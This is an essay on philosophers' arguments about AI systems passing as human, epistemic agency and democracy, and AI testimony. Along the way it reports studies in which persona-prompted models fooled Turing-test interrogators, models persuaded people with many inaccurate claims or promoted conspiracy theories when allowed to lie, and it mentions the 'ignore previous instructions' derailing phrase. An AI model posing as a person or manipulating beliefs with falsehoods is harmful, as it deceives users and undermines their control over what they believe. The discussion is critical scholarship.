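# Philosophers on AI, epistemic agency and "counterfeit people"

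## Dennett's argument against counterfeit people

A counterfeit person is an AI system that can pass for a human being. The American philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett gave such systems that name in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay in *The Atlantic* (16 May 2023), and wanted governments to outlaw them. A year earlier, another philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh, had argued that AI weakens citizens' control over their own beliefs and so endangers democracy. Both worried about what happens to people's beliefs when machines produce much of what is said.

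*Epistemic agency* is the control a person has over forming and revising their own beliefs. *Epistemic autonomy* means deciding for oneself what to believe and how to inquire, including when to rely on others. In philosophy, *testimony* means telling someone something so that they may believe it on the teller's word. Most of what people know about medicine, distant places or last week's news comes from testimony, so it matters a good deal who or what provides it.

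### The intentional stance

Dennett's argument rests on the *intentional stance*, an idea he had been working on since 1971. To take this stance toward something is to predict what it will do by treating it as having beliefs, desires and reasons. For example, someone playing against a chess computer could in principle work out its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its code, but hardly anyone could do this during a game. It is far easier to assume that the computer wants checkmate, knows the rules and the position, and will choose a sensible move on that basis.

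The intentional stance works very well on people, but it adds almost nothing to our understanding of a thermostat if we already know how the switch operates. Dennett also made the bolder claim that a system has beliefs to the degree that the stance succeeds in predicting it, and that no hidden extra fact settles whether it really has them. This claim raises a problem discussed later.

People also adopt the stance in everyday life. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, noted that when they do, they usually go on, without noticing, to treat the thing as a person, which is a moral and legal status and not just a way to predict behavior. Counterfeit people exploit this tendency. (Eric Schliesser is a philosopher whom Dennett once taught, and he commented on a draft of the *Atlantic* essay.)

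### From talk to lost consent

The essay is short and covers a lot of ground quickly. The philosopher John Danaher, who tried to turn it into a chain of premises in *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, found the job "far from easy". Put in order, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Anything that talks sensibly sets off the intentional stance. Dennett thought the pull "almost impossible to resist, even for experts".
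2. Once such systems are common, people online can no longer assume that they are talking to a person. Even if they learn reliable ways of exposing the fakes, having to check costs a great deal of trust.
3. Whoever controls the systems can steer what people attend to, and through that what they believe. Dennett had in mind the richest and most powerful people, corporations and governments.
4. Some citizens let the systems talk them into policies and convictions that leave them more open to the next round of manipulation. Others stop paying attention altogether.
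5. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and neither group is in a position to give it.

Dennett's opening claim has decent support. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) begin by observing that many people feel compelled to treat language models as if they had inner lives like our own. In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine had philosophical conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's language models, and became convinced that it was sentient. He knew that LaMDA was a machine. So people can fall into the habit Dennett described even when a machine isn't disguised as a person, though a disguise presumably makes this more likely.

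The middle of the chain contains a tension, though, because manipulation works on people who still trust what they hear, while the damage to trust consists in people ceasing to do so. Dennett's division of people into the manipulated and the passive is perhaps best read as an answer to this, in which those who still trust are manipulated and those who don't give up. But that leaves out citizens who become more selective about whom they believe, and Dennett needed some reason to think there will be few of them. Danaher makes the related objection that the same technology can tutor people and help them overcome obstacles, so the argument succeeds only if the uses that undermine agency far outweigh those that strengthen it.

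Schliesser adds that digital environments are not the whole of a civilisation. Politicians still vote in person and couples still turn up to their weddings, while banks and governments have long run an arms race against identity thieves. This gives people more time than Dennett's tone would suggest. It doesn't help much with political argument, a good deal of which now happens on screens. (Whether democracy really needs *informed* consent is a separate dispute.)

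Dennett also claimed that "unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons can reproduce", and added that evolution is not restricted to living organisms. He presumably meant that evolution needs only copying, variation and unequal success. Software is easy to copy and vary, and the versions that hold people's attention best would tend to multiply. In his main argument, the danger is that the systems do what their owners want, whereas if they evolve, even the owners lose control. One could accept either fear without the other, and the argument about consent depends only on the danger from systems that do what their owners want.

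### "Tools, not colleagues"

Dennett (2019) made much of this argument four years earlier in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, an essay in *Wired*. The essay starts from a 1950 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that machines, though helpless by themselves, might let some people tighten their control over the rest. Dennett thought the AI of the day was not an agent, because it could not be moved by reasons. He concluded that "we're making tools, not colleagues", and that the great danger is failing to appreciate the difference.

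Dennett put part of the blame on Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game, now known as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a human judge by text alone that it is human. Dennett suspected that this brilliant idea had misdirected the field, because a challenge to fool judges rewards creating the illusion of a person behind the screen. Designers had been adding "cutesy humanoid touches" ever since ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s that convinced some users they were having a heart-to-heart conversation. Dennett wanted the profession to condemn such touches as false advertising.

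Dennett considered training people to detect the imitation. He imagined an inverted Turing test, in which the human judge is the one tested. People would need to spot a powerful system's weaknesses before getting a licence to operate it. But he also worried about what such training would do to the trainee. He called the capacity to look at an apparent person and refuse to treat it as one "an ugly talent, reeking of racism or species-ism". This objection seems to me too little noticed in the later debate, because it explains why he targeted the makers of counterfeit people instead of just warning the public.

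By 2023 Dennett's tone had hardened. He called for criminal penalties, watermarks and strict liability instead of the licences and bonds he had proposed in 2019, and he no longer described machines as helpless by themselves.

### How well machines pass

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, tested whether readers could tell Dennett's answers to philosophical questions from a language model's imitations. In March 2022 they further trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on most of Dennett's writings, 15 books and 269 articles that he had given them. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, on topics such as consciousness, free will and God. Dennett wrote a short paragraph in reply to each. The researchers kept four of the model's answers to each question, screening them for length and a couple of other faults but never picking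 the better ones. Readers saw all five answers in random order and tried to identify Dennett's. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues tested 425 people, including 25 experts on Dennett's work, most of whom had read more than a thousand pages of it. The researchers expected the experts to score at least 80%, but they scored 51%. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog did about as well, at 48%. The 98 ordinary participants with university degrees scored 24%, which is statistically no different from guessing.

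The experts had to pick Dennett's answer from among four decoys, so their success rate of about half was well above the one in five expected from guessing. But two of the questions contained a giveaway. They concerned the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model mostly used surnames, and the experts did best on these two. Unlike in a conversation, nobody could ask a follow-up question. Danaher guesses that the experience contributed to Dennett's alarm the next year, which is plausible, though nobody seems to know whether it did.

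Researchers have since tested models newer than GPT-3 in live conversation. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen 2026), a study first circulated in 2025, ran the game much as Turing described it. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a human and a machine simultaneously for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants and analysed 1,023 games. Some models received only an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. A later round with 205 new participants used fifteen-minute games and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5.

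| Machine | Picked as the human, 5 minutes | Picked as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, bare instruction | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, bare instruction | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, bare instruction | 21% | – |

A machine that nobody can tell from a person would score 50%. GPT-4.5 with its persona scored significantly higher, so interrogators took it for the human more often than they took the actual human. Jones and Bergen say this can happen because the test measures how well a speaker fits the interrogator's *idea* of a human, and of a machine, and real people don't always fit the interrogator's idea of a human.

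The models' need for a persona is little reassurance, since anyone who sets out to deceive can write one. The researchers also found no sign that knowing about language models, or chatting with them often, made interrogators more accurate. This fits Dennett's remark about experts, although the researchers did not recruit any AI specialists. Interrogators were more often right when they typed nonsense or tried a stock phrase for derailing a chatbot, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions, but few people open a conversation with a stranger that way. The interrogators also knew that one of the two they were talking to was a machine and were trying to identify it, which most people online are not doing.

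A small study suggests that the result also holds outside American English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail a Turing test in Finnish, which has far less training text than English and a wide gap between its written and everyday forms. They had the model write its own persona. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the study can't rule out a modest ability to tell the model from a human. In 23 exchanges, a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and only 2 of those verdicts were correct.

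Speech was harder for machines, at least until recently. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, played recorded conversations to 397 people, who took nine voice systems for human only 7% to 31% of the time. They recognised real humans 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Here experience did help: the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. But Li and colleagues had collected these judgments by mid-September 2025, on systems such as GPT-4o, and they attributed the failures mostly to rhythm, emotion and missing "um"s, which look like problems engineers can fix.

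So Dennett was right that people can no longer assume there is a person at the other end of a text conversation. These experiments don't support the later steps of his argument, because nobody tested whether being fooled changed what people went on to believe or do.

### Can Dennett call them fake?

One objection to Dennett's argument draws on his own philosophy. A commenter on *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, imagined someone who has read Dennett on the intentional stance and finds it *useful* to treat counterfeit people as real. If a system has beliefs to the degree that the stance predicts its behavior, and the stance predicts a chatbot's behavior well, then the chatbot has beliefs. Calling it "counterfeit" seems to restore the deep distinction between real and apparent minds that Dennett spent his career trying to remove.

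Something similar had already come up in the GPT-3 experiment, where one question was whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett answered that smart machines have no beliefs because they are not autonomous agents and cannot act on them. Only 5 of the 25 experts identified this answer as his. Eleven chose a machine-generated answer saying that some existing robots may already have beliefs, and several readers later said that Dennett's real answer fit poorly with his early work. Dennett partly agreed. In a July 2022 letter, he said he wished he had added that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort, to which we do attribute beliefs when we take the intentional stance.

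Still, the complaint conflates being an intentional system with being a person. According to a comment on Daily Nous, apparently the one Danaher credits to the philosopher David Wallace, being an intentional system is a matter of degree, and chatbots are one "a bit". The commenter adds that being a person requires more, including consciousness and the capacity for pain, and that Dennett's theory allows for two systems whose behavior can be predicted about equally well from the intentional stance, though only one is conscious. Dennett wrote in 1971 that whatever else a person might be, a person is an intentional system, but it doesn't follow that every intentional system is a person. A chatbot could therefore be an intentional system to some degree and still be a counterfeit person.

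I'd put less weight on the degree than on the difference in kind, if only because the degree keeps changing. In 2023 the commenter found that the intentional stance "gives out pretty quickly" with ChatGPT. A year later *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay in Dennett's memory, argued that the stance is the best available tool for explaining what language models do.

Dennett told the philosopher Tim Sommers that language models, unlike persons, have no higher-order desires, which are desires about their own desires, like a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. He had pointed out elsewhere that robots are too invulnerable to make credible promises. Danaher suggests that machines lack sentience, or a sense of themselves as lasting through time. None of these differences is guaranteed to rule out machine personhood permanently. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems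 without any sentience could in principle count as persons under the account of the political philosopher John Rawls, who wanted a conception of the person that did not depend on contested philosophical doctrines. Some will take that as a reason to drop Rawls's account, but it does show that the line between persons and other intentional systems is itself in dispute.

Dennett could accept this. He thought artificial persons were possible in principle but didn't want anyone to build them. A counterfeit also doesn't have to be inferior. He once allowed that a perfect imitation of a wine would be as good as the original but still counterfeit. A system that lets people believe it is human deceives them, however rich its inner life. And as Danaher says, a large number of talking systems controlled by one owner would be alarming even if every one of them were a person. The consistency objection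 therefore shows that Dennett sometimes spoke loosely about belief, but it doesn't refute his political argument.

### Counterfeit money and the king's revenue

Dennett opened his essay by comparing counterfeit people to counterfeit money. Societies have always treated counterfeiting money as a grave crime, he wrote, because it undermines the trust they depend on, and counterfeit people do the same on a larger scale. Schliesser doubts this history, arguing that counterfeit coins mainly hurt the sovereign, who needed to pay salaries and collect taxes in a currency under royal control. Where gold and silver were scarce, he says, false coins could even help trade, and the death penalty for forgery disappeared once power moved to parliaments in the early nineteenth century.

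In the first comment under Schliesser's post, Tim Worstall refined the point by distinguishing two kinds of counterfeiting. Some counterfeiters used cheap metal, which destroyed confidence in the coinage. Others used the right metal but bypassed the royal mint, which cost the king his cut for running it. England punished both savagely in the eighteenth century, but only the cheap coins gave ordinary people a reason to distrust their money.

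This weakens Dennett's appeal to the severity of the old laws. The fact that rulers hanged counterfeiters tells us little about how much counterfeiting harmed everyone else, so it can't show how severe the new laws should be. But Worstall's distinction also helps Dennett. A chatbot posing as a human is much more like the coin of cheap metal than the coin of proper metal from the wrong mint, because it isn't what it passes for, and people who find out have reason to doubt the next one.

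The analogy with money matters less to Dennett's argument than its place at the top of the essay suggests. Danaher notices that Dennett starts with trust when he discusses money but has moved to freedom by the time he discusses people. Dennett doesn't mention coins when he traces the steps from talk to lost consent. The analogy does add the idea of debasement, which Jones and Bergen take up. Simulated company might lower the value of real company, much as counterfeit notes lower the value of genuine ones. This worry is as much about friendship as about democracy, and so far it is a conjecture.

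### Whose advantage is at risk?

Danaher suspects that the people most frightened of counterfeit people may be protecting their own position, just as kings may have punished counterfeiters to protect theirs. He cites several early studies of generative AI at work. In three, each on a different kind of job, the less skilled or less experienced workers gained the most, and a couple found that highly skilled workers hardly gained at all. This is good for equality of opportunity, but it means that what Danaher calls the cognitive elite, people with advanced degrees who have done well out of the information economy, lose an edge. Talk of personhood might then be a distraction from this economic threat. Danaher counts himself in this elite and admits that he is speculating.

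He also heavily qualifies this argument. He notes that the studies were early and covered only a few tasks, and that AI may eventually replace everyone. Unless workers build their own AI systems, he expects most of the gain to go to the companies that own the systems. The elite may also fight back, which could itself be disruptive. He grants that his argument doesn't address Dennett's fears about manipulation and freedom, though he thinks those threats don't depend much on AI being humanlike.

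The suspicion that professors are guarding an advantage doesn't fit Dennett well. A professor with that motive would have more reason to object to systems that help a junior employee write a better report than to systems that pretend to be somebody. Dennett objected to the pretence, and he said in 2019 that we need intelligent tools, which include systems that help people write.

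## Coeckelbergh's argument that AI weakens citizens' control over their beliefs

Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, argued that AI endangers democracy by weakening citizens' epistemic agency, their control over their own beliefs. Dennett reached a similar conclusion about machines that pass for people, but Coeckelbergh's argument doesn't depend on such machines. Citizens in a democracy, he argued, need some control over their political beliefs because they express those beliefs when they vote and defend them when they argue. Someone brainwashed by an authoritarian regime can still vote, but the vote doesn't really express their own beliefs.

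The paper appeared on 22 November 2022, about a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Coeckelbergh mostly used "AI" to mean the machine learning that social media and search engines use to recommend posts, rank results and target advertisements. He also meant deepfakes, AI-made videos that can show politicians saying things they never said. He made a conceptual argument about why certain effects of AI would be bad for democracy if they occur, and repeatedly left open how far they do.

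### How AI could keep Claire from changing her mind

Coeckelbergh's main example, borrowed from the philosopher Patrick Bondy, is Claire, who grew up among white supremacists and believes that people with her skin colour are superior. Later she learns that there is no scientific evidence for this. The question is whether she can drop the belief, or at least stop relying on it. Coeckelbergh added the internet to Bondy's example, which involved no technology, and returned to it at greater length in *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025).

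Someone may deliberately manipulate Claire. For example, a political operator who benefits from racism can use AI to profile her and send her racist propaganda. Coeckelbergh's real example is Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that used information from Facebook to help Donald Trump's 2016 campaign target voters by personality type. Software also tested thousands of variations of an advertisement before the campaign placed one. The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, since a campaign can target people without persuading them. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared messages that a language model had tailored to the reader with a generic message. The tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive.

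Convincing fake videos, if common, do a different kind of damage by giving Claire reason to distrust what other people show her, and eventually her own eyes. Coeckelbergh called the resulting feeling "epistemic shame", adapting the philosopher Günther Anders's idea that people feel ashamed beside machines more perfect than themselves. A human liar has roughly the same abilities as the victim, who therefore has some chance of catching the lie. That chance shrinks if AI is better than any human at both making and detecting fakes. People must then rely on machines, and therefore on their owners, to distinguish real from fake. Coeckelbergh feared that this would invite rule by technical experts, or even totalitarianism.

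Some of this loss of confidence is reasonable. In the Turing test experiments, people often couldn't tell a chatbot from a human, so those who doubt their ability to do so are right. Courts and banks have also long relied on experts to spot forgeries. The political danger arises if a government or a few companies own all the good detectors and nobody outside can check the results. Coeckelbergh conceded that deepfakes had not yet had much political effect.

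Claire may also be in an *epistemic bubble*, a social setting that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Recommender algorithms can create one by showing her more of what she already reads and likes. If she hears only white supremacists, she won't come across reasons to reconsider. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes bubbles from echo chambers, whose members have learned to distrust outsiders. In an echo chamber, Claire might hear a good argument against her belief and dismiss it because of who made it.

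Coeckelbergh's least familiar worry is that AI makes correlations so easy to find that people stop looking for causes. Suppose Claire, who believes that white people are superior, learns correctly that white people in her society tend to be more successful. Discrimination would produce this pattern even if white people were not superior, but the correlation may be enough for her to keep her belief.

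The point about correlations is probably the weakest part of the argument. Recommender systems run on correlations, but they mostly show people posts and videos. In another of Coeckelbergh's examples, someone searches for information about COVID-19 and gets conspiracy theories, because people who search for the topic often believe them. The conspiracy theories mislead the user, who never sees that correlation. Much causal knowledge is itself statistical, such as the results of drug trials. Claire's trouble is that she has a number without an explanation, and she could have the same trouble with a number from a newspaper.

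### The price of changing one's mind

Claire is still free to give up her racism, and Coeckelbergh doesn't claim otherwise. He compares her situation with nudging, the practice of arranging options so that people tend to choose a particular one. A supermarket can display healthy food prominently and still sell crisps. Shoppers remain free to buy what they like, but the layout influences them in ways they may not notice. Similarly, Claire can change her mind, but she would have to search for evidence and weigh it, while keeping the belief takes no work. Coeckelbergh wrote in 2025 that keeping it is "the cheaper option" in the economy of belief formation.

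The problem with this comparison is that every environment makes some beliefs easier to hold than others. Coeckelbergh grants that small communities and closed organisations formed bubbles long before computers, and that television did too. AI harms Claire's epistemic agency only if it makes changing her mind harder than it would otherwise be, and no thought experiment can show whether it does.

Philosophers have also long questioned whether anyone controls their beliefs. People can't decide to believe it is raining while they look at a clear sky. If beliefs are never up to us, AI has no control to take away. In 2025 Coeckelbergh answered with what he calls a "medium voluntarist" view, on which people's beliefs depend partly on what they want and partly on their surroundings. Claire can't switch her belief off, but she can step back from it, reflect, and look for evidence. His argument requires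 only this much control, because propaganda and bubbles interfere with these activities.

On this view, people don't have to question everything. Coeckelbergh says that someone who feels very much in love needn't examine at that moment whether they are. He also points out that political beliefs are often part of the story people tell about themselves. Claire wants to become a different kind of person, which makes the change harder with or without AI.

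### What language models add

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, extended the argument to chatbots. Language models sometimes make things up in convincing prose, so users may adopt false beliefs without checking. Campaigns can use them to write targeted messages on a massive scale. Enough unreliable text could leave people unable to tell what is true. They could also stop caring, if they get used to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", talk produced without concern for whether it is true.

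Coeckelbergh is not quite consistent about what language models are made to do. He says that they are made to convince, without any aim to produce the truth, but also that their developers generally try to make them accurate. The second description is fairer to the developers, though a false answer is no less convincing because they tried to prevent it.

He also worries about models that learn from old text and, increasingly, from text that other models wrote. Their answers might be true but out of date, and might miss feelings that citizens have not yet put into words. He calls this "epistemic incest". It would be bad for democracy even if the models made no mistakes, because governments need to hear about new grievances. Chatbots that search the web keep up with the news more easily, but they can't find feelings that nobody has written down.

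### Remedies

Coeckelbergh wants schools to teach the limits of statistics and to encourage students to doubt their own beliefs and understand other people's. He wants platforms to use software that breaks up bubbles, though he notes that existing tools tend to suit only some ideas of democracy. He argues that governments should regulate because companies that profit from these problems are unlikely to fix them voluntarily. He also takes up the philosopher Mathias Risse's proposal for "epistemic rights", which would protect people as knowers. The right to education, for example, could include training in how to reflect on one's beliefs online and handle information from AI. In 2025 he added good journalism and broader efforts against inequalities of power to his recommendations.

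These proposals are general, and Coeckelbergh admits that teaching people to consult more varied sources may not work on those in echo chambers. Another problem is that software that breaks bubbles is itself a nudge, since it changes what people see in order to influence what they believe. By his standard, it would be easier to defend if users could see what it does and turn it off.

### Does democracy need informed citizens?

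Schliesser, replying to Dennett, denied that liberal democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and his objection also threatens Coeckelbergh's argument. Schliesser thinks informed consent is probably an impossible ideal in large societies, where knowledge is divided among many specialists. People have also abused the ideal to argue for taking the vote away from others. In practice, parties, the press, interest groups, consumer associations, academics and government bureaucracies imperfectly make up for what citizens don't know. The economist Joseph Schumpeter expected even less of citizens, who in his theory only choose which elite will govern.

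Coeckelbergh has grounds for a reply, because his argument is about control more than information. Voters who know very little can still decide for themselves whom to trust, and knowing a great deal doesn't give them that control if a manipulator selected all of it. Even the "thinnest" democracy, in which citizens do nothing but vote, assumes that they have had some control over forming the beliefs behind their votes. If a company or a government could determine what people think of the candidates, the election would only measure its power. Citizens still need this control when they have the institutions on Schliesser's list, since they must choose which party or newspaper to rely on.

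But the reply shows only that democracy needs some minimum of epistemic agency. Plenty of people vote as their parents did, and elections still remove unpopular governments. AI would have to do enormous damage to people's epistemic agency before voting became pointless, but much less damage would make public debate pointless. Coeckelbergh comes close to saying this in his paper on language models, where he presents the risks as most serious for theories that expect more of citizens than Schumpeter's does.

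Coeckelbergh and Schliesser also both fear arguments for disenfranchising citizens because of their poor judgment. Coeckelbergh imagines the owners of AI asking why anyone should give power to citizens who can't tell truth from falsehood. Anyone who says that AI is ruining citizens' judgment risks supporting that argument.

### Does AI make it harder?

Coeckelbergh himself cited evidence against bubbles. Dubois and Blank argued in 2018 that people interested in politics can draw on a wide variety of media, which moderates the effect of echo chambers. Other studies found that internet users come across opposing views and engage with them, and some found that people became less polarised. So Claire may hear from more opponents than he supposes in his example, though she won't necessarily listen to them.

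*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested something close to her predicament. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group had an unrelated conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, so someone who rated their belief at 80 out of 100 would typically end up at about 64. The effect was still present two months later and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

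In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data, which the researchers released that September, cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still show a drop of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. That is reassuring, because members of the original team ran many of the follow-ups.

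In one of these, *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Talking to an AI reduced their confidence in those claims, most of all among the firmest believers. Closer to Claire's case, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found the effect described in their title, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The 2026 version of *Just the Facts*, a study of why the method works, linked larger drops in belief to factual argument and not to rapport or storytelling. People who revise a belief after hearing good evidence against it are exercising epistemic agency, since they are controlling what they believe.

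The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) describes experiments in which language models argued either for or against such theories. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and truth had no consistent advantage. Participants reported more trust in AI after it had argued for a conspiracy theory than after it had argued against one. But instructing the models to give only accurate information made them far worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

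Ordinary political opinions move too. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models. Most of the models had instructions to win them over to a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The researchers also measured what makes a model more persuasive:

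| Change to the model | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o, compared with the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the replies that a second model predicts will persuade most (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Personal information had only a small effect, which counts against the fear that Cambridge Analytica inspired. The models persuaded people by making a large number of factual claims, many of them wrong. GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use information, and 78% of the time otherwise. For the most persuasive combination of model and method, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 16 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. Those conversations contained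 about 22 checkable claims each, almost 30% of which were inaccurate. The inaccuracies don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling a model to invent information made it no more convincing.

In December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues reported similar experiments on elections in *Nature*. Brief chats moved voters in three countries toward the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Facts again persuaded better than talk about personality, and in all three countries the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, Nature Asia (2025) reports. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than elite debaters, four of them world champions. These results make Coeckelbergh's idea of epistemic shame seem more plausible than it did in 2022.

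These results don't fit his picture of Claire well. He expected AI to make beliefs easier to keep and harder to change, but chatbots make it easier to change one's mind, in whichever direction their operator chooses. That supports his broader concern about who controls the technology. It also complicates the idea that people moved by evidence are exercising their epistemic agency. Nobody can check 22 claims in a nine-minute chat, so a person may reason well from false information and reach the conclusion the operator wanted. A friendly manner may make this worse. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study in which people trusted chatbots more when they were more conversational, even when they were badly wrong.

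It is unclear how much of this happens outside experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, although most stayed longer than the payment required, and the researchers doubt that many people will choose to sit through long political arguments with a machine. In the *Nature* experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Distrust can make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting misconceptions about economics among people who had reason to think it politically biased. Claire might ask a chatbot about race and get an accurate answer, but she may not believe it if her friends have already taught her that chatbots are biased against people like them.

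## Whether to take an AI's word

Most people who ask a chatbot a question know it is a machine, but they still have to decide whether to believe the answer. Philosophers would call the answer testimony if a person had given it, and most of them think testimony needs a speaker whom others can hold to account.

### Testimony without a speaker

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P.D. Magnus gives the example of a student who says they are from Vermont. Magnus believes it because he assumes the student knows and is sincere. The student takes on some responsibility for being right. If the student is lying, Magnus can object, and others may trust the student less. This gives speakers a reason to be careful, which gives listeners a reason to believe them.

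Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the usual view of testimony. A speaker must intend to tell someone something. Others must be able to judge the speaker as rational and responsible. And a listener must be able to trust the speaker in the philosopher Annette Baier's sense, where broken trust can be a betrayal and not just a disappointment. Freiman agrees that chatbots meet none of these conditions. Yet people do get beliefs from them, and he reports changing his own views on affirmative action after discussing immigration with ChatGPT.

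In a 2023 paper Freiman argued that such beliefs don't come from reading an instrument either, because a chatbot produces sentences, while a thermometer gives a sign that someone has to interpret. He called them a third kind, "technology-based" beliefs. In 2024 he added the term "AI-testimony" for outputs that state or imply something, that an AI generated without a person directly involved, and that people take in much as they would a human's words. A recorded station announcement doesn't qualify, since a person composed it. Freiman holds the people and institutions behind the system responsible for AI-testimony, though he admits that with so many of them it is hard to say how to divide that responsibility.

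The new category is useful because it stops people from applying their reasons for believing humans to machines, but it gives no criteria for when to believe a chatbot. Freiman's definition of gaining knowledge from AI-testimony requires the statement to be true but not the system to be reliable, so as written it seems to count a lucky guess as knowledge.

### Nothing to lose

To assert something is to put it forward as true. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can do this only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. They add the second condition because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A model that has only been pre-trained, which means it has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text, fails the first condition. Developers may then fine-tune it to be correct, or "grounded",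 which roughly means faithful to its sources. Butlin and Viebahn think such a model may meet the first condition but still fails the second.

Companies train models on users' thumbs-down ratings, which affects later answers, but the system that gave the wrong answer still loses nothing it cares about.

Dennett reached a similar conclusion about promises in 2019. He had challenged students at Tufts University to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract for itself, not on its owner's behalf. He argued that even a robot that understood the clauses would be like Superman, too invulnerable to make a credible promise, because no penalty for breaking it would hurt. Prison would barely inconvenience a robot unless its designers had given it a wanderlust it couldn't switch off, and dismantling it wouldn't kill it if its software survived. Dennett asked readers to imagine people who could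 back themselves up every week, so that someone could dive off a high bridge on Saturday and start again on Sunday from Friday's copy.

Dennett's argument may prove less than he wanted. Nobody can lock up a company either, yet companies make binding contracts because they have money and a reputation to lose. Lawmakers could presumably require an AI system to hold a deposit and forfeit it if the system breaks a promise. The loss might mean nothing to the system, but the money would still compensate the other party.

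Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies for a different reason that present-day language models can assert anything. In a good conversation, each speaker shows what Almotahari calls "discursive respect", taking proper account of what the other wants from the conversation and acting accordingly. When a joint activity depends on such respect, anyone who receives it owes it in return, since otherwise they would be free-riding. We therefore owe a person an explanation or an apology if we walk away while they are mid-sentence, but we owe a chatbot neither if we close the browser tab while it is still answering. Almotahari concludes that chatbots have no discursive respect for us, because if they did, we would owe them some. And since assertion at its best passes on knowledge through this kind of cooperation, they can't assert.

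Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to video-game players who dislike hurting virtual dogs even though they know the dogs aren't real. The argument is weaker where it moves from what we owe a chatbot to what it does for us. A chatbot might reliably take account of what its user wants to know, and we might still owe it nothing, because nobody can hurt it. Almotahari answers that no such disposition plays the role of respect unless it creates a duty to reciprocate. But then the conclusion depends mostly on whether chatbots are vulnerable, and very little on how they talk.

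*Chatting with Bots* takes a middle position, calling chatbots "proto-assertors". The dispute matters less to a user than it may seem, because a thermometer has nothing to lose either and people sensibly trust its readings. Almotahari grants that an accurate enough model could pass on knowledge without giving its word, much as macaques do with their signals.

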